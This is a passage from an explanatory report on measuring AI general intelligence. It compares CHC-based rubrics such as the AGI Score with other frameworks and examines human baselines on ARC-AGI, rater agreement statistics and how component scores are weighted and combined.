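The AGI Score takes most of its components from CHC theory, while the other rubrics borrow more loosely from psychology. Hendrycks and colleagues call CHC "the most empirically validated model of human intelligence". McGrew, one of the theory's main developers, is a co-author, but the theory is also popular with other psychologists. *Giftedness* (2026), a review of theories of high ability, describes it as the most widely recognised classification of its kind. The evidence is much better for some parts of the theory than for others.

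### How psychologists arrived at the list

In *Human Cognitive Abilities* (1993), the American psychologist John Carroll reanalysed more than 460 data sets from earlier studies in which groups of people had taken a variety of mental tests. The original researchers had used different statistical methods, which made their factors hard to compare, so Carroll applied one procedure to all the data. He extracted factors from the correlations between tests, then looked for broader factors in the correlations between those factors, and repeated the step where the data allowed.

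The result was a hierarchy of more than 70 narrow abilities, eight broad ones and g. The broad abilities were fluid intelligence, crystallised intelligence (acquired knowledge), memory and learning, visual perception, auditory perception, retrieval, and two kinds of speed. Similar groupings appeared repeatedly when different researchers used different tests, which is the best evidence for the broad abilities. But an ability can appear in the hierarchy only if someone has tested for it. Psychologists have given far more tests of vocabulary than of smell or negotiation, so Carroll's list partly reflects their interests.

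Cattell and Horn had meanwhile developed a similar list, starting from the distinction Cattell drew in the 1940s between fluid and crystallised intelligence. They differed from Carroll mainly in not accepting a single general factor above the broad abilities. McGrew combined the two models in 1997, and the result became known as CHC theory.

The list has grown since then. Joel Schneider and McGrew's 2018 version included smell, touch and several movement abilities, with emotional intelligence as a tentative addition. It also divided long-term memory into learning efficiency (how well people store new information) and retrieval fluency (how easily they recall stored information). Most recent published counts of the broad abilities are 16 or slightly more, compared with Carroll's eight.

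According to Hendrycks and colleagues, almost all the major intelligence tests that psychologists give to one person at a time moved towards a CHC design in the late 1990s and 2000s. This shows that test designers found the theory useful, but it also weakens some of the later evidence for it. If designers choose puzzles because they are supposed to measure fluid reasoning, and drop the ones that fit badly, a later factor analysis is likely to find a fluid reasoning factor. Tests built on other theories provide a more independent check, and their results often fit a CHC structure too. But they can also fit other structures, such as a rival theory's division of abilities into verbal, perceptual and image-rotation groups.

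### Is g an attribute or a summary?

Carroll thought g was a real ability that influences performance on every mental test. Horn thought it was a kind of average, whose content depends on which tests the researcher includes. Wendy Johnson and colleagues tested Horn's claim in 2004 by comparing the results of adults who had taken three different sets of tests. The general factors from the three sets correlated almost perfectly, so g does not seem to depend much on the choice of tests, at least when the tests are varied enough.

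But a stable factor still need not be a single ability. The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that tests can correlate positively even if no general ability exists. Suppose that the mind contains 10,000 small processes, that a person's strength in one says nothing about their strength in another, and that each test draws on a random selection of them. A vocabulary test uses 6,400 of the processes and a set of pattern puzzles uses 4,900. On average, they will have 64% of 4,900, or 3,136, in common. If every process matters equally, the correlation between the two tests is the number of shared processes divided by the square root of the product of the two totals:

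3,136 ÷ √(6,400 × 4,900) = 0.56.

This is also the correlation between vocabulary and pattern puzzles in the made-up table used to introduce factor analysis. If arithmetic uses 3,600 processes and digit recall uses 2,500, the other five correlations also match the table. A single factor therefore explains the results perfectly, but it only summarises how much the tests overlap, and nobody in the example has a general ability.

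McGrew, Schneider and colleagues name two modern alternatives to a causal g in *A Psychometric Network Analysis of CHC Intelligence Measures* (2023). Process overlap theory resembles Thomson's idea but gives a larger role to processes that many tests require, such as controlling attention. According to dynamic mutualism, abilities strengthen one another as they develop. For example, a child with a large vocabulary learns more from an arithmetic textbook, so vocabulary and arithmetic skill become correlated even if they were unrelated at first.

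A summary of test scores can predict outcomes even if the scores have no single common cause. Similarly, a share index can help forecast the value of a pension fund even if no single cause moves all the shares in it. So g is useful because it predicts success at school and work, as its supporters often point out, but this doesn't show that g is a single cause.

Neither view of g supports treating an AGI Score as a measure of g, because anyone can add up a machine's ten scores even if the abilities they measure have nothing in common.

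### Do scores for broad abilities add much to g?

Zaboski, Kranzler and Gage (2018) describe how psychologists in the early 1900s concentrated on a person's general level of intelligence, whereas experts now widely recommend examining strengths and weaknesses in the CHC broad and narrow abilities. Cognitive profiles apply the same idea to AI systems.

Two 2019 reviews, John Wasserman's *Deconstructing CHC* and Gary Canivez and Eric Youngstrom's *Challenges to the Cattell-Horn-Carroll Theory*, question whether the theory can support this use. Canivez and Youngstrom object that the theory merges two models that disagree about g and rely on different statistical methods. They also argue that the scores for broad abilities add little reliable information once a psychologist knows a person's overall score.

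For example, suppose a fluid reasoning score is the sum of two puzzle tests, each with a loading of 0.7 on g and 0.4 on the part of fluid reasoning that is separate from g. Squaring these loadings shows that g accounts for 49% of the variation in each test and the separate part of fluid reasoning for 16%. The remaining 35% comes from chance and skills that only one of the tests requires.

When the psychologist adds the tests together, the variation that they share builds up faster than the rest:

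- g contributes (0.7 + 0.7)² = 1.96.
- Fluid reasoning contributes (0.4 + 0.4)² = 0.64.
- Everything else contributes 0.35 + 0.35 = 0.70.

The total is 3.30, of which g accounts for 59% and fluid reasoning for only 19%. Differences between people's "fluid reasoning" scores would therefore mostly reflect g. Using four such tests instead of two would make the score more reliable but raise fluid reasoning's share only to 22%. Under a common guideline, psychologists should interpret a broad ability's score separately only if its share is at least 50%, and Canivez has found that most broad scores in widely used tests fall well short of this.

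Defenders of the broad scores can reply that the calculation first attributes everything all the tests share to g, and only the remainder to fluid reasoning. If g is only a summary, as in Thomson's example, there is no separate ability to remove, and the 19% understates how well the score measures reasoning. McGrew and colleagues make a related objection to factor analysis, which assumes that test scores reflect hidden entities such as g. They instead used a network model to analyse scores from the Woodcock–Johnson, a test McGrew co-wrote. The scores came from the people aged 9 to 19 whom the publisher had tested to establish the test's norms.

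A network model links two tests directly if they remain correlated after the researcher accounts for all the others. In the earlier fictitious table, pattern puzzles and arithmetic correlate at 0.42, but both also correlate with vocabulary. The correlation that remains after accounting for vocabulary is

(0.42 − 0.56 × 0.48) ÷ √((1 − 0.56²) × (1 − 0.48²)) ≈ 0.21.

The researcher repeats this for every pair of tests, controlling for all the others, and draws the stronger links as a map. Broad abilities can then appear as clusters of closely linked tests, without g in the model. This shows that the critics' calculation depends on the choice of model, but g could still be real, because a network with enough links can reproduce any table of correlations, including one that a single general ability produced.

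In *Carroll’s Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, McGrew (2023) defends Carroll's model. McGrew presents Carroll's previously unpublished analysis of 46 cognitive and achievement tests, then analyses their structure with a bifactor model, which links each test directly to g as well as to a narrower group. The results favoured Carroll's three layers over two prominent alternatives. But McGrew also concedes part of Canivez and Youngstrom's objection to the merger by recommending that CHC be treated as a family of related theories instead of a single theory.

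The broad groupings of human abilities therefore have good support, while their exact number and the status of g remain unsettled. The dispute over broad scores also matters less for machines than for people. Separate scores may add little for a person, because someone who is good at mathematics usually has at least a reasonable memory, but GPT-5 had full marks for mathematics and none for long-term memory storage. Finding out whether AI abilities generally vary together would require scores from many systems.

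### The components side by side

The table compares the 2018 list of CHC abilities with the components of the four rubrics. The matches are approximate because two rubrics may use the same word for different tasks. Emotional intelligence is the tentative addition to the CHC list.

| CHC broad ability | AGI Score | Google DeepMind's taxonomy | OECD scales | ADeLe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning | On-the-spot reasoning | Reasoning; problem solving | Problem solving | Logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; learning and abstraction |
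| Language and general knowledge | General knowledge; reading and writing | Memory for facts; language in perception and generation | Language; knowledge, learning and memory | Verbal comprehension; verbal expression; everyday knowledge |
| Specialised knowledge | Science, social science and history, within general knowledge | Memory for facts | Knowledge, learning and memory | Four scales for academic subjects |
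| Mathematical knowledge | Mathematics | Within reasoning and problem solving | No separate scale | Formal sciences |
| Reading and writing | Reading and writing | Within perception and generation | Language | Verbal comprehension; verbal expression |
| Working memory | Working memory | Within executive functions; attention is separate | No separate scale | Left out, though attention and scanning overlaps with it |
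| Learning efficiency | Long-term memory storage | Learning; memory | Knowledge, learning and memory | No test of lasting memory |
| Retrieval fluency | Long-term memory retrieval | Memory; flexibility, within executive functions | Partly in creativity | No separate scale |
| Visual processing | Visual processing | Perception; spatial problem solving | Vision | Spatial reasoning, in text only |
| Auditory processing | Auditory processing | Perception | No separate scale | Left out |
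| Processing speed; reaction speed | Speed | Measured across all faculties | No separate scale | Left out |
| Smell; touch | Left out | Mentioned without details | No separate scale | Left out |
| Movement (three abilities) | Mouse pointer only | Motor control, within generation | Manipulation; robotic intelligence | Left out |
| Emotional intelligence | Partly in theory of mind and visual perception | Social cognition | Social interaction | Modelling other minds |
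| No close equivalent | Avoiding made-up answers; generating images and video; quality of voice | Metacognition; most executive functions | Metacognition and critical thinking; creativity | Knowing what one knows; critical thinking; identifying relevant information; three extraneous dimensions |

Of the rubrics, the AGI Score is the closest to CHC theory. It follows the 2018 list of CHC abilities in separating memory storage from retrieval, but it merges general with specialised knowledge and combines the different kinds of speed.

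These choices affect the total, because every component is worth 10 points. If Hendrycks and colleagues had followed the older version of CHC, which has a single component for long-term memory, GPT-5 would have scored 2 on that component, the average of its 0 for storage and 4 for retrieval. Its total would have been 55 out of 90, or 61% instead of 57%.

Starting from Carroll's eight abilities would have had the opposite effect. Knowledge, literacy and mathematics would have counted together as crystallised intelligence, working memory would have been grouped with memory storage, and the speed tests would have formed two components. Averaging the published scores within these groups gives GPT-5 a total of about 48%. A designer could cite work on CHC for any of the three lists, so the theory does not determine a total even with equal weights.

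Google DeepMind's taxonomy divides the mind differently. Burnell and colleagues treat fluid reasoning as one kind of problem solving, and put working memory under executive functions because it involves attention and sometimes reasoning as well as memory. They separate learning, which acquires information, from memory, which keeps it, and avoid the distinction between short-term and long-term memory, which they think may be specific to the human brain. A system that can recall old facts but not update them has a learning problem, while one that learns a fact and later loses it has a memory problem. They acknowledge that the two may be hard to tell apart in tests.

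Burnell and colleagues also include forgetting as an ability, because removing wrong or outdated information makes memory more efficient. They don't treat creativity as a separate faculty, partly because judgements of quality are subjective, but they include some of the processes behind it, such as switching between ways of thinking.

The OECD rubric has the fewest divisions within memory and knowledge, while ADeLe divides knowledge and reasoning in the most detail. However, ADeLe can't test lasting memory, because its scales rate individual questions, and testing whether a system remembers something for two days requires at least two sessions.

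### What is missing, and what does not belong?

According to Messick, a test can fall short by covering too little of a construct or by measuring something else. A list of components can fall short in the same ways. Whether it does depends on what the designers claim to measure, so leaving out an ability on the CHC list is not automatically a mistake.

Hendrycks and colleagues aim to measure only the mind, which justifies leaving out strength and dexterity. It does not explain why hearing earns up to 10 points and touch earns none, since recognising an object by touch also requires the mind to interpret signals from a sensor. The difference could be justified on practical grounds, because most computers have microphones and few can sense objects by touch, but that reason has more to do with current equipment than with intelligence.

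Social ability is a more serious gap under the paper's own definition, because a well-educated adult can usually cooperate, negotiate and recognise when someone is offended. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that several of their components include interpersonal skills. Commonsense questions test empathy, image captioning requires recognising facial expressions, and theory of mind has its own 2 points. In one theory of mind example, Mary picks up a can of crisps that has gone mouldy inside, and the system must say whether she is likely to know. To answer correctly, the system must keep track of what Mary can see, but a correct answer doesn't show that it could calm her down if she complained. Burnell and colleagues list cooperation, negotiation and persuasion separately.

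The AGI Score also has no component for metacognition or attention, and planning is worth only 1 point. These abilities affect some of its other tests, but a system's profile would not directly show a weakness in any of them.

Theory of mind is an addition to CHC's account of fluid reasoning, which mainly covers finding rules, drawing conclusions and reasoning with quantities. The addition is reasonable, since an adult who could not work out what other people believe would have great difficulty in everyday life. But CHC's evidence for fluid reasoning does not cover theory of mind, so counting it as reasoning needs its own justification.

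The 4 points for avoiding made-up answers also measure something that matters, but "retrieval" is a doubtful label for it. Psychologists usually measure retrieval by how quickly people produce ideas or words, whereas a system can avoid inventing facts by knowing more or by admitting ignorance more often. Taken literally, the rule would award all 4 points to a system that declined to answer every question. Burnell and colleagues classify the ability to judge whether one's answer is correct as metacognition, which seems a better label for much of what this test measures.

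Image generation fits the definition of AGI least well. Burnell and colleagues give it as an example of an ability that AI systems have and people lack. People can draw, but only by moving a hand, and the AGI Score otherwise leaves out most movement. A system that equalled an educated adult in every mental ability could still lose 3 points for lacking an image generator. GPT-5 earned 2 of its 57 points for generating images and another 2 for the quality of its voice.

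### Abilities that everyone has

Even a perfectly accurate version of CHC theory could omit abilities that a mind needs. Factor analysis finds abilities through differences between people, so it can't detect an ability that everyone has to the same degree. If 1,000 adults all score 20 out of 20 on a test, their scores can't correlate with anything. Similarly, having two legs would not appear as a factor in a study of sprinters who all have two legs.

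One mental example is object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight. Healthy adults all have it, so a study of how they differ would not reveal it, but a robot without it might stop looking for a cup once someone put a box in front of it. Burnell and colleagues were able to include object permanence in their taxonomy because they also drew on experiments and studies of patients, which can reveal abilities that healthy adults share.

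Conversely, people can differ in abilities that a mind could do without. CHC theory includes sense of smell and musical judgement, for example, but a person with neither can still be highly intelligent. The theory provides evidence that people differ in these abilities, but no evidence about how much a general intelligence needs them.

Human abilities may also depend on one another in ways that machine abilities do not. People generally learn to recognise letters before they can understand a written story, so for them a letter test is a sensible check on a basic reading skill. GPT-4 scored zero for letters and words but earned 2 of the 3 points for reading comprehension and all 3 for writing. Language models receive text in chunks that often contain several letters, so a model can understand a sentence and still have trouble spelling a word in it.

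CHC theory is therefore a good source of candidate abilities for a rubric, but designers need other evidence to decide which ones are necessary. For example, they could find systems that are weak in one ability and strong in the rest, and record which real tasks those systems fail.

### A shorter list from the same theory

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, also start from CHC theory but use only five domains: mathematics, fluid reasoning, visual processing, language, and sensory and motor abilities. They aim to judge whether an AI system is a plausible model of the human mind, and they use the five domains to measure how general it is. A system gets 1 for covering a domain, 0.5 for covering part of it, and 0 otherwise. The generality score is half the average of the first four domains plus half the score for sensory and motor abilities.

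A chatbot that fully covered mathematics, reasoning and language, and partly covered vision, would average 0.875 in the first four domains, but its generality would be 0.44 because it would have no sensory or motor score. A robot with full marks for sensing and moving would score at least 0.5 even if it had no language or mathematics. On the AGI Score, the same robot would get almost no points for movement. Da Pelo and colleagues give the body this much weight because they consider it central to human thought, a judgement that does not come from CHC theory.

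Their generality score leaves out memory and speed, which they expect a separate measure to capture. That measure compares a system's accuracy, errors and response times with those of people. It will reflect memory only if the evaluator chooses tests that depend on it. It also rewards similarity to people, so a system that answered ten times faster than people would get 0.53 for speed, while one that took the same time as people would get 1. The AGI Score would give both systems the same speed point.

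## What fixes the points of a scale, and do raters agree on them?

A rubric's components determine what it rates, but each level or percentage also needs an anchor, or reference point, and changing the anchor can change the rating of the same performance. In an imaginary example, an AI system answers 42 of the 60 questions on a statistics test correctly. Three groups of people have taken the same test, with scores in each group following a bell curve, and an examining board has set a pass mark of 45.

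| Anchor | Average score | Standard deviation | The system's position | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representative sample of adults | 30 | 9 | 91st percentile | Expert |
| Well-educated adults | 38 | 8 | 69th percentile | Competent |
| Skilled adults (people who use statistics at work) | 46 | 8 | 31st percentile | Emerging |
| Fixed pass mark of 45 | | | 3 marks short | Fail |

The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average. Against the representative sample, the system is (42 − 30) ÷ 9 = 1.33 standard deviations above average, and 91% of a bell curve lies below that point. The ratings in the first three rows use the thresholds from Google DeepMind's 2023 levels, which are the 50th percentile for Competent and the 90th for Expert. The same system could truthfully be called an expert or worse than most people who do the work, depending on the comparison group.

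### Whom the rubrics compare machines with

The published rubrics use nearly all of these anchors.

| Rubric | What fixes its points |
|---|---|
| Levels of AGI | Adults who have the skill in question |
| Google DeepMind's 2026 protocol | A representative sample of adults who finished upper secondary school |
| AGI Score | A well-educated adult, exam candidates, the people tested for various benchmarks, and fixed marks |
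| OECD indicators | Written descriptions, some of which refer to the general population and others to skilled people or the world's best |
| ADeLe | A rule of thumb about how many people could answer a question |

Burnell and colleagues chose their group as a compromise. They wanted to sample widely, but many real situations require knowledge that people acquire only as adults, usually through formal education.

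The AGI Score mixes its reference groups the most. A 5 on an AP exam often puts a student in the top fifth of candidates, but students tend to choose subjects they are good at. Suppose one student in 20 takes AP Chemistry. The top fifth of them would be the top 1% of all students if the candidates are the best 5% at chemistry, but only equivalent to the top 20% if they are no better at it than other students. The true figure is presumably in between. The candidates have also just spent months studying the subject, unlike a well-educated adult who last studied it 20 years ago.

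For theory of mind, Hendrycks and colleagues take their "human-level" marks from two benchmarks, so each mark depends on whom that benchmark's designers tested. For Raven's puzzles, they compare the system with "a human population" without saying which one. Because the puzzles are private, a grader needs results from people who took those same puzzles, and the percentile means little unless we know who those people were.

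### When a step is not a unit

An ordinal scale, such as finishing places in a race, puts results in order without fixing the distances between them. On an interval scale, such as temperature in degrees Celsius, equal differences in the numbers represent equal differences in the quantity. Anyone who adds or averages rubric levels treats them as points on an interval scale.

The AGI Score's rule for Raven's puzzles can give equal credit for very unequal gains. On each form of the test, a system earns 1 point for reaching the 50th percentile and a second for reaching the 90th, so a rise from the 49th to the 50th percentile earns as much as a rise from the 50th to the 90th. On the usual IQ scale, which has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, the first rise is about 0.4 IQ points and the second about 19.

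Three imaginary systems can therefore earn the same total with very different results:

| System | Puzzles in words | Puzzles in pictures | Points | Average of the two on the IQ scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50th percentile | 50th percentile | 1 + 1 = 2 | 100 |
| B | 90th percentile | 49th percentile | 2 + 0 = 2 | 109 |
| C | 89th percentile | 89th percentile | 1 + 1 = 2 | 118 |

The rule also averages percentiles across the two private puzzle sets before awarding points, and percentiles are not evenly spaced either. A system at the 78th percentile on one set and the 99th on the other averages 88.5, which earns 1 point. On the IQ scale, these results are about 112 and 135. Their average, 123, corresponds to the 94th percentile and would earn 2 points.

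IQ points are an imperfect alternative, because test publishers typically produce them by fitting people's ranks to a bell curve. This does not establish that the step from 85 to 100 represents as much reasoning ability as the step from 100 to 115. But the two methods give different answers about whether the system should get the second point, and the AGI Score's definition includes no reason to prefer averaging percentiles.

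### Is the human score on ARC-AGI-2 60% or 100%?

A human anchor also depends on how researchers combine many people's results into one number. When the ARC Prize foundation launched ARC-AGI-2, the second version of its ARC-AGI grid puzzles, it published a results table with two rows for a "human panel" (ARC Prize, 2025). One row gave the panel's average, 60%, and the other gave the share of tasks that at least two people had solved, 100%.

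Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, describe the tests behind these figures. In a conference room, 407 people made 13,405 attempts at 1,848 candidate puzzles, many of which did not make the final benchmark. There are at least six ways to state how well people did:

| Definition of the human score | Result |
|---|---|
| Successful attempts at all the candidate puzzles | 62% |
| Successful attempts at puzzles, after selection | 66% |
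| Successful attempts, grouped by task (some tasks contain several puzzles) | 75% |
| Panel average in the launch table | 60% |
| Average on the semi-private set used to rank AI systems, as a critic estimates it | 53% or lower |
| Tasks that at least two people solved | 100% |

The critic's estimate comes from a LessWrong essay, *arc agi 2 human baseline surpassed updated*, which objects to the use of 100% as the human score on the leaderboard. No individual is known to have solved all 120 tasks in the semi-private set. If ten people each have a 60% chance of solving a task, the chance that at least two of them succeed is

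1 − 0.4¹⁰ − (10 × 0.6 × 0.4⁹) ≈ 0.998,

so a panel of people who each score 60% will almost always reach 100% by this definition. The foundation also used the two-person rule to select the tasks, which guaranteed the result. As the essay points out, some very hard tasks will pass such a filter by luck. A task that only one person in ten can solve has about a 26% chance of passing if ten people try it.

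Whether a system is above or below the human level depends on which figure is used for that level. A version of Google's Gemini model later scored 85%, far above the average person's score but below the figure on the leaderboard.

The 60% average is also an imperfect measure of people's ability, because it partly reflects the payment scheme and ambiguity in the tasks. Chollet and colleagues counted any puzzle that someone viewed for more than five seconds as an attempt, so a person who looked at a puzzle briefly and skipped it lowered the human score. Participants received $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each task they solved. The essay notes that this gave them a reason to abandon hard tasks quickly and look for easier ones. Some tasks may also have more than one reasonable answer. ARC Prize acknowledges this and allows both people and AI systems two guesses, but a perfect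 reasoner could still miss the intended answer.

Other benchmarks show the same gap. In *H-ARC* (2024), about ten people recruited online tried each task in the first version of ARC-AGI, and 98.8% of the tasks were solved by at least one person. ARC Prize lists an average human score of 64% on that version. On *ARCANA* (2026), a test of analogies, people averaged 69%, although 96% of the tasks were solved by at least two of the six participants.

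### A baseline that moved

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of games without instructions. A system's score for each level it completes is the ratio of human actions to its own actions, squared. At first, the human count came from the second-best player. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* announced a change to the median player, because a lucky early choice could make the second-best result almost impossible to match.

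Suppose five people complete a level in 10, 12, 15, 20 and 30 actions, and an AI system takes 30. The system scores (12 ÷ 30)² = 16% under the old rule and (15 ÷ 30)² = 25% under the new one for the same play. The real rule change and a higher cap on the score for each level together raised overall scores by only about half a percentage point, but scores from before and after the change are not strictly comparable.

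The "median player" in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) is the median among only those players who completed the level. In one public game, only 2 of 14 players finished, so the baseline for its last level comes from two people. The foundation describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, but in its table for the 25 public games, only 145 of 342 plays (42%) ended in success. A system that matches the baseline on every level has therefore done better than the typical member of the public.

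### How good are human baselines?

Weak human comparisons are an old problem in AI evaluation. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) examines SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tasks on which AI systems appeared to overtake people, and concludes that its human baselines are unreliable. For some tasks, the human score came from the majority vote of five workers on 100 questions. A majority vote can be much more accurate than one person's answers. If five people are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 94% of the time. Pay ranged from $3.60 an hour on one task to $23.75 on others, so the workers probably did not all try equally hard.

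Recent studies vary just as much in whom they recruit. *AwarenessBench* (2026) compares language models with high-school students, PhD students and IT engineers. Reporting the groups separately is good practice, but each has only 12 people, so each person accounts for about eight percentile points. *Think Fast* (2026), which estimates how long tasks take people, recruited participants through the researchers' professional networks. It has 31 participation records, but the researchers cannot tell how many different people these represent. It calculates times only from the 68% of attempts that succeeded, so, as in ARC-AGI-3, people who found a task too hard have no influence on the baseline.

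Online studies can't easily control how hard participants try. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) tested 517 people and found that scores often differed because some tried harder than others. To correct for this, it took the 80th-percentile score from 20 attempts at each problem and combined these scores into a single "human" meant to represent an average person who was paying attention. This probably overcorrects, because someone who reaches the 80th percentile on every problem is far more consistent than most people and would probably rank well above the 80th percentile overall.

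The conditions under which people are tested also differ. The 424 participants in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) could search the internet and use AI tools, as long as they did not rely on AI alone, while participants in AwarenessBench could use neither. The "human scores" in the 2026 study therefore partly measure other AI systems. They may suit a study of how people and AI work together but would be a poor anchor for human ability. ARC-AGI-3 is better in this respect because it gives people and AI systems the same information and tells neither whose test it is.

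*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' knowledge of chemistry and biology, says developers should report how many people took the test, their qualifications, how they were recruited, the testing conditions and any important differences from the AI's test. Developers have to justify summarising the human results with anything other than the mean or the measure used for the model. Rubric developers who followed this standard would have to explain a choice such as "at least two people" or "the 80th percentile".

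### How examiners set and renew standards

Organisations that test people have formal methods for setting a pass mark. In the Angoff method, named after the American psychometrician William Angoff, a panel of expert judges imagines a candidate who is only just good enough to pass. Each judge estimates the probability that this candidate would answer each question correctly. The sum of a judge's estimates is the score that judge expects the candidate to get, and the average of these scores across the panel becomes the pass mark. Panels often revise their estimates after discussing them and looking at real candidates' results.

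The pass mark of 45 in the statistics example could have come from five judges whose totals were 41, 43, 45, 47 and 49. The system's 42 correct answers would have met only one judge's total. Publishing the five totals would show readers how much the result depended on the panel.

None of the rubrics appears to use this method. Hendrycks and colleagues require 90% on each of two planning benchmarks without describing how they chose that figure. The OECD's experts judged which description fitted existing AI, but did not estimate how a system that had just reached a level would perform on particular questions. ADeLe comes closest because its raters consider each question separately, but they rate what the question demands, not how likely a borderline system is to answer it correctly.

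Norms also go out of date. In many countries, average performance on intelligence tests rose by roughly three IQ points a decade for much of the twentieth century, though the rise has since slowed or reversed in some. At that rate, an average person would score about 106 on norms that were 20 years old. Test publishers therefore renorm their tests by giving them to a new sample of people and resetting the average to 100.

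No AI rubric seems to have updated its human norms yet. Google DeepMind has not published any norms for its ten faculties, and the AGI Score's human baselines for theory of mind come from papers published in 2023 and 2024. If people's abilities change, perhaps because they use AI for tasks they once did themselves, a system's percentile could rise or fall even if the system stays the same.

### What happens at the top of a scale

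Renorming does not help once systems outperform everyone in the sample, because a system that barely beats the best person and one that makes a tenth as many mistakes both rank above 100% of people. The AGI Score has a similar limit in mathematics, where GPT-5 already had full marks.

Chollet and colleagues report that the first version of ARC-AGI reached this point. People at the higher end of the ability range could solve more than 97% of its tasks without much effort, so the tasks were too easy to cover the full range of human reasoning. The foundation responded by writing harder versions. It calls the difference between AI and human-level AGI a moving target that requires new tests as systems improve.

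A new version of a test makes progress visible again, but its scores can't be compared directly with the old ones. An early version of OpenAI's o3 model scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1 and an estimated 4% on ARC-AGI-2. Someone who knew only the two percentages might think the model had become worse. Test publishers include some of the same questions in both versions and use the results to convert scores from one to the other. ARC Prize also had some shared tasks, and used them to estimate the 4%. ADeLe's proposed extension should keep old and new scores comparable, because it leaves the levels below 5 unchanged.

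### Measuring agreement with weighted kappa

Even a well-chosen anchor is of little use if two raters apply it differently. Suppose that two graders each give 40 answers 0, 1 or 2 points. The table shows how many answers received each combination:

| | Grader B: 0 | Grader B: 1 | Grader B: 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Grader A: 0** | 7 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| **Grader A: 1** | 2 | 15 | 3 | 20 |
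| **Grader A: 2** | 1 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| **Total** | 10 | 20 | 10 | 40 |

They agree on 29 answers, or 73%. That sounds good, but they would agree on some answers even if they marked at random. It also treats a disagreement of one point like a disagreement of two. Weighted kappa corrects for both problems:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance).

The graders are one point apart on 10 answers and two points apart on 1. Counting the two-point disagreement twice gives a total of 10 + 2 = 12.

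The chance figure is the disagreement we would expect if each grader's totals stayed the same but their marks were unrelated. Grader A gives 0 to a quarter of the answers and Grader B gives 1 to half of them, so this combination would occur for an eighth of the 40 answers, or 5. The four combinations one point apart add up to 20. The two combinations two points apart would occur for 2.5 answers each and count double, which adds 10. The expected disagreement is therefore 30, and weighted kappa is 1 − 12 ÷ 30 = 0.60.

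A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa also depends on the weights. Squaring the distances, another common choice, would raise the result to 0.65, so evaluators should report which weights they used.

The correction for chance matters most when one mark is very common. If two graders each give 0 to 90% of answers and 1 to the rest, they will agree on 82% by chance alone. ADeLe's agreement figure of 0.86 comes from an index that doesn't account for how often the raters chose each level, so it isn't comparable with a kappa of 0.86.

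### What evaluators report

Many AI evaluations report no measure of rater agreement that corrects for chance. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps, and found that 26 reported none. By Caban's count, about 80% either reported none or reported one that was incomplete or did not fit the study's design. Caban chose the papers to illustrate different problems, so these proportions may not hold for the whole field.

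In the survey, Caban and three language models from different companies independently classified all 55 papers. Their agreement on whether a paper reported any chance-corrected measure was 0.83 on Krippendorff's alpha, an index similar to kappa that allows for more than two raters. Deciding whether the measure was suitable required more judgement, and the raters' estimates of how often it had a problem ranged from 61% to 84%. Agreement on a simple question is therefore weak evidence that the same raters will agree on a harder one.

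Caban also examined four widely used agent benchmarks. Three apply a fixed rule to decide whether the agent succeeded, so there is no second rater to compare. The fourth uses a language model for part of its grading, but has no published comparison of that model with human graders. A fixed rule can still be wrong. Caban cites a study in which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of a benchmark's airline booking tasks.

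There is no universal standard for acceptable agreement. Researchers often call a kappa above 0.61 "substantial". Caban criticises this label because it comes from behavioural research and has no special authority in AI evaluation. Caban proposes an alpha of at least 0.67 for exploratory work and 0.80 for scores used to decide whether a company may deploy a system. The two graders in the example would probably fall short of both thresholds.

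Of the rubrics, only ADeLe reports a figure for agreement between raters. Hendrycks and colleagues give none for the AGI Score, and neither the OECD nor Google DeepMind appears to have published one for its framework. The OECD could partly fill this gap by publishing the level each expert chose before discussion, which would show whether the experts behind a rating of 3 agreed from the start or compromised between 2 and 4.

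## How should component scores be combined?

Graders who agreed on all ten of GPT-5's component scores could still disagree about its total. The AGI Score is a plain average, which assumes that the components have comparable units, that they deserve equal weight, and that strength in one fully makes up for weakness in another. The first assumption is doubtful because one point can stand for a small gain or a very large one. The other two would matter even if the units were comparable.

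Statisticians face the same choices when they combine several measures of a country's condition into one index. The 2008 *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*, published by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives an example of two countries scored on four indicators. One scores 21, 1, 1 and 1, and the other scores 6 on all four. Both average 6, although life in the two countries would be very different. The geometric mean, which is the fourth root of the four scores multiplied together, is about 2.1 for the first country and 6 for the second.

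The handbook also warns that the weights in an average set how much of a gain on one item makes up for a loss on another, which need not match how important people think each item is. Because the AGI Score uses equal weights, a system can lose ten points in memory storage, gain ten in speed and keep the same total. A designer who considers that a bad trade has to change either the weights or the method of combining scores.

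### How much do the weights matter?

Hendrycks and colleagues gave every component a weight of 10% to favour breadth. The table shows the two models' scores, with each component rescaled to run from 0 to 100. It also shows the weights that would give GPT-5 its highest and lowest totals if other designers could set each weight anywhere from 5% to 20%, as long as the weights add up to 100%.

| Component | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Weights for GPT-5's highest total | Weights for GPT-5's lowest total |
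|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80 | 90 | 20% | 5% |
| Reading and writing | 60 | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| Mathematics | 40 | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 70 | 10% | 5% |
| Working memory | 20 | 40 | 5% | 20% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 5% | 20% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 40 | 40 | 5% | 10% |
| Visual processing | 0 | 40 | 5% | 5% |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 60 | 5% | 5% |
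| Speed | 30 | 30 | 5% | 20% |
| **GPT-5's total** | | | **75.5%** | **41%** |
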